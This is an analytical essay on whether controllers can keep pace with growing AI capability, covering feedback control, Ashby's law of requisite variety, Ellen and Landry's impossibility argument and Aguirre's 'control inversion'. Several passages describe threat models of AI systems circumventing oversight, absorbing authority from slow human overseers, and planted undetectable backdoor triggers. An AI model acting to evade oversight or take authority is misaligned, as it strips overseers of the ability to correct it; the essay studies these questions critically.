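# Whether a controller can outgrow the system it controls

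## What it means for a controller to outpace what it controls

Controlling something means keeping it within chosen limits while other things push it out of them. A thermostat does this for a room, and a pilot does it for an aircraft. In most problems that engineers learn on, the thing under control stays roughly the same from year to year, as with a house that does not become harder to heat each winter.

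Some writers on AI safety, the field that works on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, think that this assumption fails for AI. AI systems become more capable every year, and these writers argue that people can stay in control of them only if their own power and ability to predict grow even faster. They also argue that nobody can achieve this for sufficiently advanced AI. This position combines at least three claims, which differ considerably in what they require.

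### Thermostats, furnaces and fog

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, starts with a household furnace. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and compares it with the setting. If the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Once the room is slightly warmer than the setting, the furnace goes off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats. In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace heats the house to 65°F and keeps it close to that temperature.

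A *controller* is whatever senses a system, decides what to do and acts on the system to keep outcomes within chosen limits. Here it is the thermostat and the furnace together, but a program, a person or an institution can also be one. The house is the *controlled system*, which engineers call the plant, though they usually count the furnace as part of it. A *disturbance* is anything that would push outcomes outside the limits if the controller did nothing, such as a cold night or an open door. The *control loop* is the repeated cycle of sensing, modelling, deciding and acting. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, shortens the cycle to sensing, computation and actuation. A thermostat's only model is a built-in assumption that burning gas warms the room, while in a government department modelling may be most of the work.

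Two abilities matter in such a loop, and arguments about AI often confuse them. The first is power, or what a system can bring about. The furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year, and a better thermostat can't make up for a furnace that is too small. The second is predictive capability, or what a system can foresee. The Pearson chapter compares plain feedback to driving in thick fog, where the driver sees only the road just ahead. Power station operators can look further ahead because they know how demand rises and falls over a day, so they can have the boiler ready in advance.

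Up to a point, a controller can make do with less foresight if it measures well and responds strongly. The chapter's example is cruise control at 65 miles an hour. With the throttle fixed, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles an hour. If the controller reads the speedometer and corrects hard, the same slope slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile an hour, even though the controller has no information about the hill. But if it corrects too hard, the loop itself begins to amplify small deviations, as a public-address system does when it is turned up until it squeals.

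### Being ahead, growing faster, having enough

Outpacing the system it controls could mean any of three things for a controller. On the *lead* reading, the controller is more capable than the system now. On the *growth* reading ("the inequality" for short), its capability grows at least as fast as the system's. On the *margin* reading, its *available control* (the amount of control it can exert) exceeds the *required control* (the amount needed to keep outcomes within the chosen limits).

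A controller that starts out more capable than the system it controls can still fall behind if the system improves faster. For example, a controller might start out twice as capable as the system, on any chosen scale, and improve by 20% a year while the system improves by 50%. They draw level when 2 × 1.2^t = 1.5^t, which gives t = ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1 years. Each doubling of the initial lead delays this by only another 3.1 years, so a controller that starts out ten times as capable falls behind in the eleventh year.

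One reading of "outpace" is "grow faster than." In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express this mathematically as a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand and restrain them. By definition, the gap widens if C_AI rises faster than C_control, but they note that this is not evidence that capabilities are in fact outrunning control. A widening gap also doesn't mean that control is lost, because the safeguards may have had capacity to spare. An arrangement may have been unsafe all along even if the gap stays constant.

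"Faster" is also ambiguous. Sienicki and Sienicki compare absolute rates of change, while people usually describe AI progress in percentages, and the two measures can disagree. In the first year, the controller that starts ten times as capable as the system gains 2 units and the system gains half a unit. The controller is growing four times as fast in absolute terms but less than half as fast in percentage terms, and the percentages determine which is ahead in the eleventh year.

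A worse difficulty is that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that scoring AI capability and oversight from 0 to 1 and subtracting would not help, because giving two unrelated indices the same endpoints does not make them comparable. Capability would have to be measured by the demands it places on particular safeguards. They prefer a separate requirement for each way of failing, since a single total can hide a weakness in one safeguard when the others improve.

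Once capability enters as a demand on safeguards, the comparison is the one in the margin reading. Heating engineers make the same comparison when they check whether a furnace can deliver more heat than the house loses on the coldest day. Both figures are in the same unit, and there is no need to ask whether the furnace is more capable than the house. Remmelt Ellen, who thinks the control of advanced AI is impossible, puts his own case in this form in the forum post *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, where he asks whether the extent of control possible is greater than the extent of control necessary. Another advantage of the margin reading is that it shows two ways of staying in control, which are to increase the control available, as with a bigger furnace, or to reduce the control needed, as with insulation.

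### How fast the requirement grows

The growth and margin readings are connected, and a small model shows how. It comes from no published source and its only job is to keep the arithmetic straight. Let S be the capability of the controlled system and suppose that required control R grows as a power of it:

R = k × S^a

Here k is a constant, and the exponent a determines how steeply required control rises as the system becomes more capable. If the system's capability grows by 50% in a year, required control rises by a factor of 1.5^a.

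| Exponent a | Required control after a year in which the system grows 50% | Required control once the system is ten times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 22% | 3.2 times the original |
| 1 | up 50% | 10 times the original |
| 2 | up 125% | 100 times the original |

With a = 1, the controller has to match the system's growth, which is exactly the inequality. With a = 0.5, a controller that improves by 25% a year, half the system's rate, gains a little margin every year. With a = 2, a controller that improves by 80% a year, faster than the system's 50%, still falls behind. If it began with twice the control it needed, the surplus would be gone in 3.1 years.

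Whether the inequality is right therefore depends on a. Given enough margin at the start, matching the system's growth is sufficient whenever a is 1 or less. In the long run, it is necessary only when a is 1 or more. A writer who says that controllers must grow faster than what they control therefore assumes something about a, usually without saying so.

In a loosely related setting, a does fall on either side of 1. Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, compared the number of parts that mainly coordinate other parts with the size of the whole system. In their model, conflicts arise between pairs of components. If any component can clash with any other, the number of possible clashes grows roughly as the square of the number of components. If each regulator can settle only a limited number of clashes, the number of regulators must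 grow as the square too. Dividing the system into compartments removes most of the pairs, so the number of regulators needs to grow only in proportion to the number of components.

The data roughly match the model. In small bacteria, where almost everything mixes with everything else, the number of regulatory genes grows as the 1.65th power of genome size. The number of lawyers in American cities grows as the 1.28th power of the working population. For managers, the exponents range from 0.94 in US federal agencies down to 0.72 in South Korean companies. With these exponents, a 50% increase in size would mean about 95% more regulatory genes in a bacterium, 68% more lawyers in a city, or 34% more managers in a South Korean company.

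None of these numbers is the value of *a* for an AI system. They measure size, and the number of managers does not show how well they manage. Yang and colleagues also compared different organisations with one another instead of following each as it grew, and they warn that the two methods can give different results. Still, the exponent in their data depends on how the system is built. Bacteria face a limit at the size where every additional gene would have to be a regulator, and the way to grow past it is to reorganise.

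### Control of what?

Required control is the control needed to keep outcomes within limits that somebody has to choose. Much of the writing on AI treats control as a relation between two things. For example, Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, adopts the definition that system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states A desires. If people are A and an AI is B, losing control means losing the ability to steer the AI.

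Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people care about. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a lottery by winning it once, because one win is not reliable success. In their example, a farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook will go hungry. The thermostat is not in control because it sets no goals. The household is in control and uses the thermostat and heater to achieve its goals.

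They list four things that being in control takes:

- The person or group must be able to set goals, and to change them when they fail or stop making sense.
- There must be a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The loop must have enough capacity to deal with the disturbances it meets, a condition that goes back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, but a thermostat that took one reading a year would fail as well.
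- Where the work passes through subsystems with goals of their own, those goals must fit the larger one well enough.

A controller can be in control with little steering. A delivery company, for example, sets routes, schedules and bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers, and it is in control of its deliveries if the parcels arrive on time. Tighter supervision might even do harm, since Chin and colleagues observe that enforcing alignment usually narrows what a subordinate can do when something unexpected happens.

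The definition lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a group could lose most of its influence, lower its ambitions to match, and still qualify as in control. Requiring that people be able to set and reset goals only partly prevents this. But steering a system does differ from getting the outcomes one wants, and the difference affects the exponent. If control means approving each thing an AI system does, the control required rises with the number of things it does. The control required to keep the food supply reliable while AI systems operate somewhere in the economy may rise faster or slower than that.

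Being safe is also different from being in control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, points out that parents try very hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. A chief executive, by contrast, controls employees who follow orders but may disagree with all of them. Someone who expects a well-disposed superior AI to look after people can accept that controllers will be outpaced without being very worried, because that expectation is about safety and doesn't contradict the claim about control.

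### Why the question arises for AI

AI developers now use AI to build AI, which affects both how much oversight their research needs and how much it gets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the "oversight gap". Some effects of automation widen this gap. Automated researchers work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. Each decision may also carry higher stakes if progress speeds up, and a company may employ fewer people who know the code well enough to spot a mistake. Other effects narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored continuously in ways human employees would not accept, and can help to build the tools that check them. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects are larger, but they propose 14 metrics for finding out. They also distinguish the capacity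 for oversight from its use, since a company with plenty of capacity may decide not to use it.

Time is part of the requirement too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists having time to intervene while it can still change the outcome as a condition of meaningful human control. It cites stock exchanges, which halt trading at a preset level when prices move faster than people can think. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the corresponding lag in AI development, where important changes to a system come faster than they can be assessed and responded to. The lag does no damage by itself if existing restrictions already cover the change or if the developer waits, though a developer in a race may not want to.

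People can also lose control without any contest of abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. Chin and colleagues add cases in which no AI system gains control: courts swamped with fabricated evidence, and journals swamped with fake submissions. In these cases, AI increases the disturbances, and therefore the control required, until the institution cannot keep up. Aguirre expects a more drastic outcome. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, summarises Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* as a warning that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people instead of granting it.

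Researchers have not settled whether a less capable system can oversee a more capable one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists techniques that may allow this among the subjects that need work. It notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that would act as overseers, and that better oversight methods could help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. In that case, an advance in available control would also raise the required control.

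## The argument that control must fall behind

If every improvement in control also raised the amount of control required, a controller could keep improving and never catch up. In a 2023 forum post, Ellen argues that people would be in this position with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He learned the argument from his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry.

Ellen uses "AGI" in a narrower sense than most people do. He means machinery that learns in many domains and no longer needs people to run it, repair it or build more of it. A fully automated economy would count, and GPT-4 did not. Such machinery "stays safe" if somebody can guarantee an upper limit on the probability that it will, over decades or centuries, kill everyone. With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

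1. An AGI stays safe only if something keeps its effects on the world within the narrow range of conditions in which people can live.
2. This takes a control loop that senses what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with a standard of safety and corrects the system.
3. Each of these five steps has limits that no engineering can remove, so some of the AGI's effects always escape.
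4. As the AGI grows, its effects multiply faster than the loop's ability to deal with them, and enlarging the loop adds still more effects.
5. The effects that escape do not cancel out. Over time they push the world towards conditions that suit machines and kill people.
6. Therefore the control possible is less than the control necessary, and no AGI can stay safe.

### A limit at every step

Landry went through almost the same five steps on a podcast in 2023. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he thinks that the failure of any one step would make safety impossible and that all five fail.

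*Sensing* fails because effects spread everywhere, but sensors are only in particular places. Sensors also compress what they record, and noise hides faint signals. A change too small to measure can still grow large.

*Modelling* would require the machinery to contain a model of its own interactions with society and the natural world, which may be more complex than any model it could hold. It would also have to model code it has not yet learned, which depends on inputs nobody has seen.

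*Simulating* fails when the only way to learn the outcome of a process is to let it happen. Landry compares this to a message from an alien civilisation that might harm its readers in ways they can discover only by reading it. The comparison is based on Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem and rules out any general method for telling what an arbitrary program will do.

*Comparing* means putting very different effects on a common scale, and people disagree about which values to use. *Correcting* takes time because inspecting a piece of code takes many processor cycles, and by the end it may be too late to correct the code's effects. The AGI can't stop while it inspects itself, because the inspecting part would stop too.

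These limits exist, but Ellen doesn't say how large they are. He poses most of them as questions for academics, such as how far local sensors can detect effects that spread through the environment. Such questions have quantities as answers. Premise 3 is only that something escapes, so it doesn't require those quantities, but the conclusion does because it compares two amounts.

### Why more control might not help

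Ellen thinks that adding more sensors, monitoring and computing power makes matters worse. He argues that working out all the physical side effects of one circuit in an AGI takes many other circuits. Each of those has side effects of its own, so the AGI needs an even larger collection to monitor them. He also says that the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially with the number of components.

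The claim of exponential growth depends on groups of every size mattering. The number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of components, though that is already bad enough for the controller. Ten components form 1,023 groups, counting single components, and twenty form more than a million. For the required control to grow like that, a large share of these groups would have to do something dangerous that none of the smaller groups within them does. Engineers try to prevent this by dividing systems into compartments.

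*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a milder version of the same problem as a "control paradox". People add tools to monitor and explain a complex AI system so they can control it, but these tools may themselves be hard to understand. A regulator then has to judge both the model and the explanation tool, which can be harder than judging the model alone. Ellen adds that such tools can make developers overconfident. Developers may give a system more freedom because it passed inspection, when any remaining faults are ones the tool can't detect.

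Whether the extra work makes control impossible depends on how much of it there is. Suppose that bringing 100 interactions under control creates 20 new ones that also need control. Controlling those creates 4 more, then 0.8, and so on, and the total approaches 125. If the first 100 create 90 and the same ratio holds, the total approaches 1,000, which is much larger but still finite. The total grows without limit only if the first 100 create 100 or more. Ellen claims that monitoring one circuit takes many circuits, which would put AGI in this last group, but he offers no measurement to support the claim.

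Ordinary error correction is far outside that group. An Ethernet frame can carry 1,500 bytes of data with a 4-byte checksum that catches nearly all transmission errors, and the checksum doesn't need a checksum of its own. A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what people want, could design a successor with so much error correction that its code would practically never become corrupted before the heat death of the universe.

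Ellen replied that this gives error correction magical powers. On a server, spare copies repair flipped bits, checksums catch damaged packets and virus scanners catch known malicious programs. Each of these layers has its own kinds of fault, which the protection on the layer below does not detect. For neural networks, he cited research showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the training can plant a hidden trigger that nobody can feasibly find, even with full access to the network.

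The commenter is right that redundancy can make copying errors rare. If each of three copies of a bit is wrong once in a thousand times, a majority vote among them is wrong only about three times in a million, and more copies lower the rate further. But checking a system against a copy shows only whether it has changed. A learning system is meant to change, and a checksum can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. For that, the commenter relies on the AI being aligned to begin with and able to recognise when its successor is drifting, so error correction can only preserve alignment that already exists.

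### Sandberg's toy model

Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher long based at Oxford, proposed a way to study part of this mathematically. An AGI is too complicated to reason about exactly, so he suggested studying simple functions that turn one string of bits into another. One function stands for the AGI and another for the system meant to keep it aligned. The functions vary in complexity and in what he calls *hashiness*, how thoroughly they mix information. The question is when the second function can keep the first one's output within a desired set.

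A function that copies each input bit to the same place in the output has no hashiness. To make the first output bit 0, a controller sets the first input bit to 0. Functions like cryptographic hash functions, which give the model its name, are at the other extreme. Changing one input bit flips about half the output bits, with no visible pattern. A controller with no better method than trial and error needs about a million attempts to make the first 20 output bits 0, and about a trillion to do the same for the first 40.

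But the difficulty of control depends as much on the share of outputs that are acceptable as on mixing. If half of all outputs are fine, a controller that can check an output before releasing it needs two attempts on average, however thoroughly the function mixes. Ellen recognises this and wants to know what share of the machinery's possible output sequences would be lethal, how finely the lethal and harmless ones are mixed, and whether a control system simpler than the machinery could tell them apart. He also doubts that the controller could check outputs before releasing them, since an output does its harm through a long chain of effects in the world.

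Sandberg, Landry and Ellen set up a project to prove a theorem along these lines. They had two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and planned to draft at least one paper within months. No such theorem seems to have appeared. The programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville in June 2025, listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming, and the organisers' page still listed it that way in May 2026. Sandberg's talk at the workshop was about theoretical limits to control, and its title included the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

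One critic of Landry's work guessed that the collaboration would prove something correct but only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. Nobody can check this guess until there is a paper. Even a good theorem about hashiness would need an estimate of how hashy real AI systems are. People train AI systems to respond usefully to instructions, which is very different from scrambling those instructions, though the effects of the responses on a whole society may be much harder to trace.

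### The chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Anthony Aguirre argues mainly from speed and complexity, and much less from the physics of side effects. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that meaningful control of an AI system requires people to be able to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks such control is essentially unattainable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

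He compares people to a chief executive who lives at 1/50 the speed of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company. A full year for the company is 7.3 days for the executive, enough time for about 1,050 ten-minute decisions without any sleep. In Clark's summary, the employees mean well but can't wait, so they develop procedures to get things done without the executive and gradually transfer the real authority to themselves.

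The story is persuasive partly because nobody in it has to be hostile. On Clearer Thinking, Aguirre imagines being a good employee who works a thousand times faster than the boss and has orders to invent a fusion reactor. The employee wants to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. Asking means a long wait, and after a few of these most people would decide for themselves.

Still, whether 1,050 decisions a year is enough depends on what the executive needs to decide. The head of a firm with 50,000 employees is already outnumbered by far more than fifty to one and sees almost nothing of what they do. Such firms stay under control through goals, budgets, audits and layers of managers. Aguirre's executive lacks managers who are both trustworthy and fast, so the comparison depends partly on whether anyone can supply them. Speed also affects some of his five requirements more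 than others. Understanding and overriding decisions take the executive's time while the company is running, but boundaries set in advance do not, if they hold.

The executive could also make the company wait. Aguirre grants on Clearer Thinking that a system that has to keep coming back for approval runs at human speed. He thinks people can't have both autonomy and control. The developer's choice of how much autonomy to allow therefore sets much of the required control. Aguirre argues in his paper that competition and commercial pressure push developers to hand over decisions. Laws or agreements could change those incentives, though.

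Aguirre's conclusion is therefore weaker than Ellen's. *Control Inversion* leaves open a technical route to controlled superintelligence through systems that developers formally verify, build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. He says this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities, but that obstacle does not rule out control.

### Incomplete and insufficient

Many impossibility results in this area concern complete control. *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider) defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable, partly because of incomputability and unverifiability. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gathers evidence from several fields that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

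A theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows how little can follow from results of this type. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation of an AI model is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, the two disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation would itself be a program for the model, and the model would be no more complex than its explanation.

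So every simplified explanation of a complex model is wrong somewhere, but the theorem allows it to be wrong in one case in a trillion or in half of all cases. The size of the error depends on the model. According to the paper, simple explanations of a function chosen completely at random do about as well as a coin toss. For functions with more regularity, a simpler explanation can reach the same accuracy. This difference is close to what Sandberg's hashiness is meant to capture, and the theorem also doesn't determine where real AI systems fall.

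Jim Rutt, who hosted Landry on his podcast, made a similar objection using the example of bridges. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, he had learned in civil engineering courses that nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand, because an earthquake or wind could be stronger than its designers planned for. Engineers reduce the risk until it is low enough to go ahead, and Rutt saw no reason to treat AI differently. He therefore doubted that Rice's theorem was relevant.

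Landry answered that bridge engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will respond to a load, and nobody has anything similar for AI. Better calculations bring an engineer closer to how the bridge will actually behave, but he said that calculations about AI don't converge in this way, just as some infinite sums never settle on a value. He even said that Rice's theorem leaves people with no approximation at all.

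The theorem does not support that claim. It rules out a single method that works for every possible program, but people can still learn a great deal about a particular one. The current lack of good equations for AI is a serious problem, but Landry would need a separate argument to show that it is permanent.

Rutt also suggested that developers could test a language model by sending it a million inputs and studying the statistics of its answers. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry agreed with this as long as the range of inputs stays the same, but he worried that an AI's outputs change its later inputs. People publish what a model writes, the next model trains on it, and after some rounds the original statistics may no longer apply.

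Landry's argument is stronger here. If a million random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. For a system that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures daily. This limit holds only while the requests resemble the tests, and the feedback Landry describes would gradually make them different. Repeated testing can help with gradual change, but it helps much less with rare disasters, because people might not survive long enough to measure how often they happen.

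### Which effects have to be under control

Ellen's monitoring argument concerns all the physical effects of an AGI's components, including microscopic ones. But a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. Most controllers likewise need to keep only a few quantities within limits and can ignore everything that does not affect those quantities.

He replies that in a chaotic system a microscopic effect can grow into a large one, and that nobody can rule this out in advance for any given effect. He is right, but a controller can often wait until the effect is large enough to notice and act before it is too large to stop. Whether the controller has time depends on how fast the effect grows and how fast the controller acts.

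The range of behaviour may be more manageable as well. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives a criterion under which an overseer has to distinguish only the kinds of behaviour that a system actually shows. This variety, in bits, is

V = log₂(1 + M × S)

where M is the size of the space of tasks and S, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the system can cover. With a million tasks, a system that can do half of them has a variety of about 19 bits, and a system that can do all of them has about 20. The requirement therefore has a ceiling, which premise 4 does not allow for. The ceiling may still be high, since 20 bits stands for a million different cases, and it rises when a system moves into new kinds of task. The same framework also requires the overseer to be quick enough and independent of the interests of whatever it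 oversees.

Ellen also thinks the neglected effects matter because of what he and Landry call *substrate-needs convergence*. Many of the conditions that machine parts need to work and to be manufactured, such as toxic chemicals and extreme temperatures, are deadly to people. Parts whose side effects happen to create these conditions will last longer and spread further than others, without any machine having to plan it. Landry estimates that this process would destroy the ecosystem within 500 years of the arrival of self-sufficient machinery.

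In another forum exchange, a critic asked why failures should build up in this way. The critic said that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet their failures do not accumulate until everyone in the building is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that the factories also depend on people. If they harmed too many workers, they would have no staff, so the human economy restrains them even when nobody is monitoring a particular danger. Self-sufficient machinery would have only its own control systems to restrain it.

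This is a good reply, but it narrows the argument considerably. The failure to correct errors now follows from machinery no longer needing people, so the argument does not cover AI systems that still rely on people for chips, power and repairs. The argument also assumes that selection would be stronger than anything opposing it. Selection works on variation, and easy, reliable copying removes most accidental variants. The remaining variants are changes the machinery makes deliberately as it learns, and whether these are harmful depends on its goals.

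Several critics have therefore asked why an AI with good goals could not notice the danger and avoid it. Ellen says that this assumes the AI can keep track of its own effects well enough, which he denies. When a commenter on the *Limits to Control Workshop* announcement asked about AI that wants people to control it, one of the workshop's organisers replied that they would not feel safe if control depended on an agent's cooperation, unless they had very strong reasons to believe that the agent was honest. This caution is sensible, but it does not show that such reasons could never exist.

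### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy observes that nobody has formally proved that people could control AGI or superintelligence. He thinks researchers should do what computer scientists commonly do, and check whether a problem belongs to a class known to be unsolvable before spending resources on it. When a commenter insisted that a suitably designed AI could be extremely robust, Ellen similarly answered that the burden of proof was on the commenter.

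There are good reasons to use this as a rule for deciding what to build. Anyone who proposes to put everyone at risk should have to show that the risk is acceptable, as regulators already require aircraft makers to do. Ellen points out that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and suggests spending a few million on the possibility that none does. Readers can find this proposal reasonable without accepting his conclusion.

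The missing proof is weak evidence about whether control is possible. Before 1903 nobody had formally established that people could control a powered aeroplane. Ellen himself says that AGI safety might turn out to be like flight, which was hard but possible, or like perpetual motion, which is impossible. Perpetual motion conflicts with conservation laws that physicists have tested for generations, but nobody has yet found a comparable law that safe AGI would break.

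Anyone who claims that control is impossible has to support that claim. A commenter on *Limits to the controllability of AGI* complained that the post dealt with two extreme arrangements and then dismissed everything between them as a trade-off that guarantees neither control nor safety. Showing that the extremes fail does not show that every intermediate arrangement fails. Another critic told Ellen that it would be easy to describe toy worlds in which an intelligent system does control its own effects, so any impossibility must come from particular facts about this world. Ellen answered that the share of its own effects that a system can control shrinks as the system grows. This restates premise 4, which is the premise that most needs evidence.

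A third critic thought Ellen had shown at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice, and Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. It might be, but practical difficulty can change as methods improve. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers on this difficulty. The first proves lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment that hold even in favourable conditions. The second concerns corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. This paper shows that the main bound does not apply to this narrow goal, and proves guarantees for it over many steps, even when the AI sees only part of its environment.

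## How many different responses a controller needs

Ellen compares the control that is possible with the control that is necessary, but he doesn't count either. The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby found a case where counting is possible. His *law of requisite variety*, published in 1956, sets a minimum for the number of different responses a controller needs. Variety is the number of distinguishable states, disturbances or responses. People often count it in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number.

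### A game with a table

Ashby derived the law from a two-player game. The first player, who stands for the disturbances, picks a row of a table. The second player, the controller, sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

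A controller that wants outcome *a* can get it against disturbances 1 and 2, but not against 3 and 4. At best, it can reduce the four possible outcomes to two, such as *a* and *c*.

No outcome appears twice in the same column of this table, so under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. The law depends on this condition, which means that a controller with *c* responses can produce a given outcome against at most *c* disturbances. If there are *r* disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes will occur, however well the controller chooses its responses. In this table, the minimum is 4/2, or two.

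A more general form of the law uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is the number of times one has to halve them to get down to one. With D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, the law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Suppose that disturbances can push the temperature of a chemical tank to any of 64 equally likely values, one degree apart, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. The controller has 8 cooling settings, or 3 bits, which lower the temperature by 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 degrees. Under the law, at least 3 bits of uncertainty must remain. The controller can achieve this minimum by always choosing the setting that brings the tank into the same band of 8 neighbouring temperatures. It can't make the band narrower without more settings.

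The proof is short. The joint uncertainty about disturbance and response is H(D) + H(R|D), and it is also H(R) + H(D|R). Here H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for somebody who knows the disturbance. The condition on the table becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), because once the response is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. So H(D) + H(R|D) is at most H(R) + H(E|R). Knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average, so H(E|R) is at most H(E). This gives

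H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) is never negative, and leaving it out gives the simpler form.

That term is important in practice because it measures the controller's ignorance. A controller that picks one of its 8 settings at random has 3 bits of variety and 3 bits of ignorance, which cancel, so its settings do nothing to reduce the uncertainty. If a poor thermometer narrows the choice to two settings and the controller tosses a coin between them, at least 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 bits remain. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits the systems theorist Arvid Aulin with a version that includes this term and one more:

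H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

K stands for buffering, the variety absorbed before the controller acts. If insulation around the tank reduces the number of different temperatures from 64 to 16, K is 2 bits. A controller with 8 suitable settings that always selects the right one could then reduce the uncertainty to 1 bit.

Three things can therefore make outcomes more predictable: more responses, better knowledge of which response to use, and more buffering. A controller with more responses also needs more knowledge, since a random choice among many is less likely to be right.

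### What happens when disturbances multiply

Suppose the range of temperatures doubles every year. After five years there are 2,048 equally likely disturbances, or 11 bits, and the controller needs 256 settings, or 8 bits, to keep the tank within the same band of 8 degrees. The number of disturbances and the number of settings have each grown by a factor of 32. In the earlier model, required control grows as a power of the system's capability. If we measure capability by the number of disturbances, the exponent is 1, so the law requires the number of settings to grow as fast as the number of disturbances, but no faster.

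Even this holds only if buffering stays the same. If better insulation adds half a bit of buffering every year while the disturbances double, the number of settings has to grow by only about 41% a year, so the exponent is 0.5.

It also matters whether we count a controller's responses or the parts that produce them. A building with 20 rooms, each of which either needs heat or doesn't, has more than a million combinations of needs. Twenty ordinary thermostats can handle them all without anyone designing a response for each combination, because the thermostats also have more than a million combinations of settings. Adding a room doubles the number of combinations but requires only one more thermostat. Ellen's claim that interactions grow exponentially with the number of components is therefore less alarming where disturbances stay local and local controllers can deal with them. It remains alarming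 where disturbances spread, because a thermostat in one room can't correct what happens in the others.

A controller's parts also have to act independently or together, as the task requires. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) gives the example of two thermostats in two rooms. If the rooms need heat at different times, thermostats that can only switch on and off together will fail. Similarly, a single national education policy can't fit towns with different needs, and letting each city set its own international trade policy would work just as badly. An army of ants can make an enormous variety of small movements, but it can shift a large object only if the ants coordinate, which leaves each ant less free to move independently.

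Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore require a controller to have at least as much variety as its environment requires at every scale, from the smallest parts to the whole. This makes the law stricter, because a large total no longer makes up for a shortage at one scale. An AI company could have thousands of people checking individual answers and still have nobody who can respond when all copies of its model make the same mistake.

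### When one response is enough

A thermostat can control a house's temperature with only two responses, on and off, even though the house can be in countless states. Ashby's Law therefore doesn't hold in general without its condition, which people often leave out. *There is no escape from Ashby's Law*, a blog post about software, says that a control system must have at least as many possible states as the physical system it controls. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), says that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance.

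The thermostat can manage with two responses partly because it acts repeatedly. Choosing on or off once a minute for an hour gives 2^60 possible sequences, about a billion billion. It also doesn't need separate responses to differences that don't affect the heating, such as the position of a chair.

The blog post's main example is better than its general statement. Somebody balancing a broomstick on one hand has to correct for tilts forwards and backwards as well as left and right. If the hand can move only forwards and backwards, the broomstick will eventually fall sideways, no matter how skilful the person is, because the controller lacks the responses that sideways tilts need.

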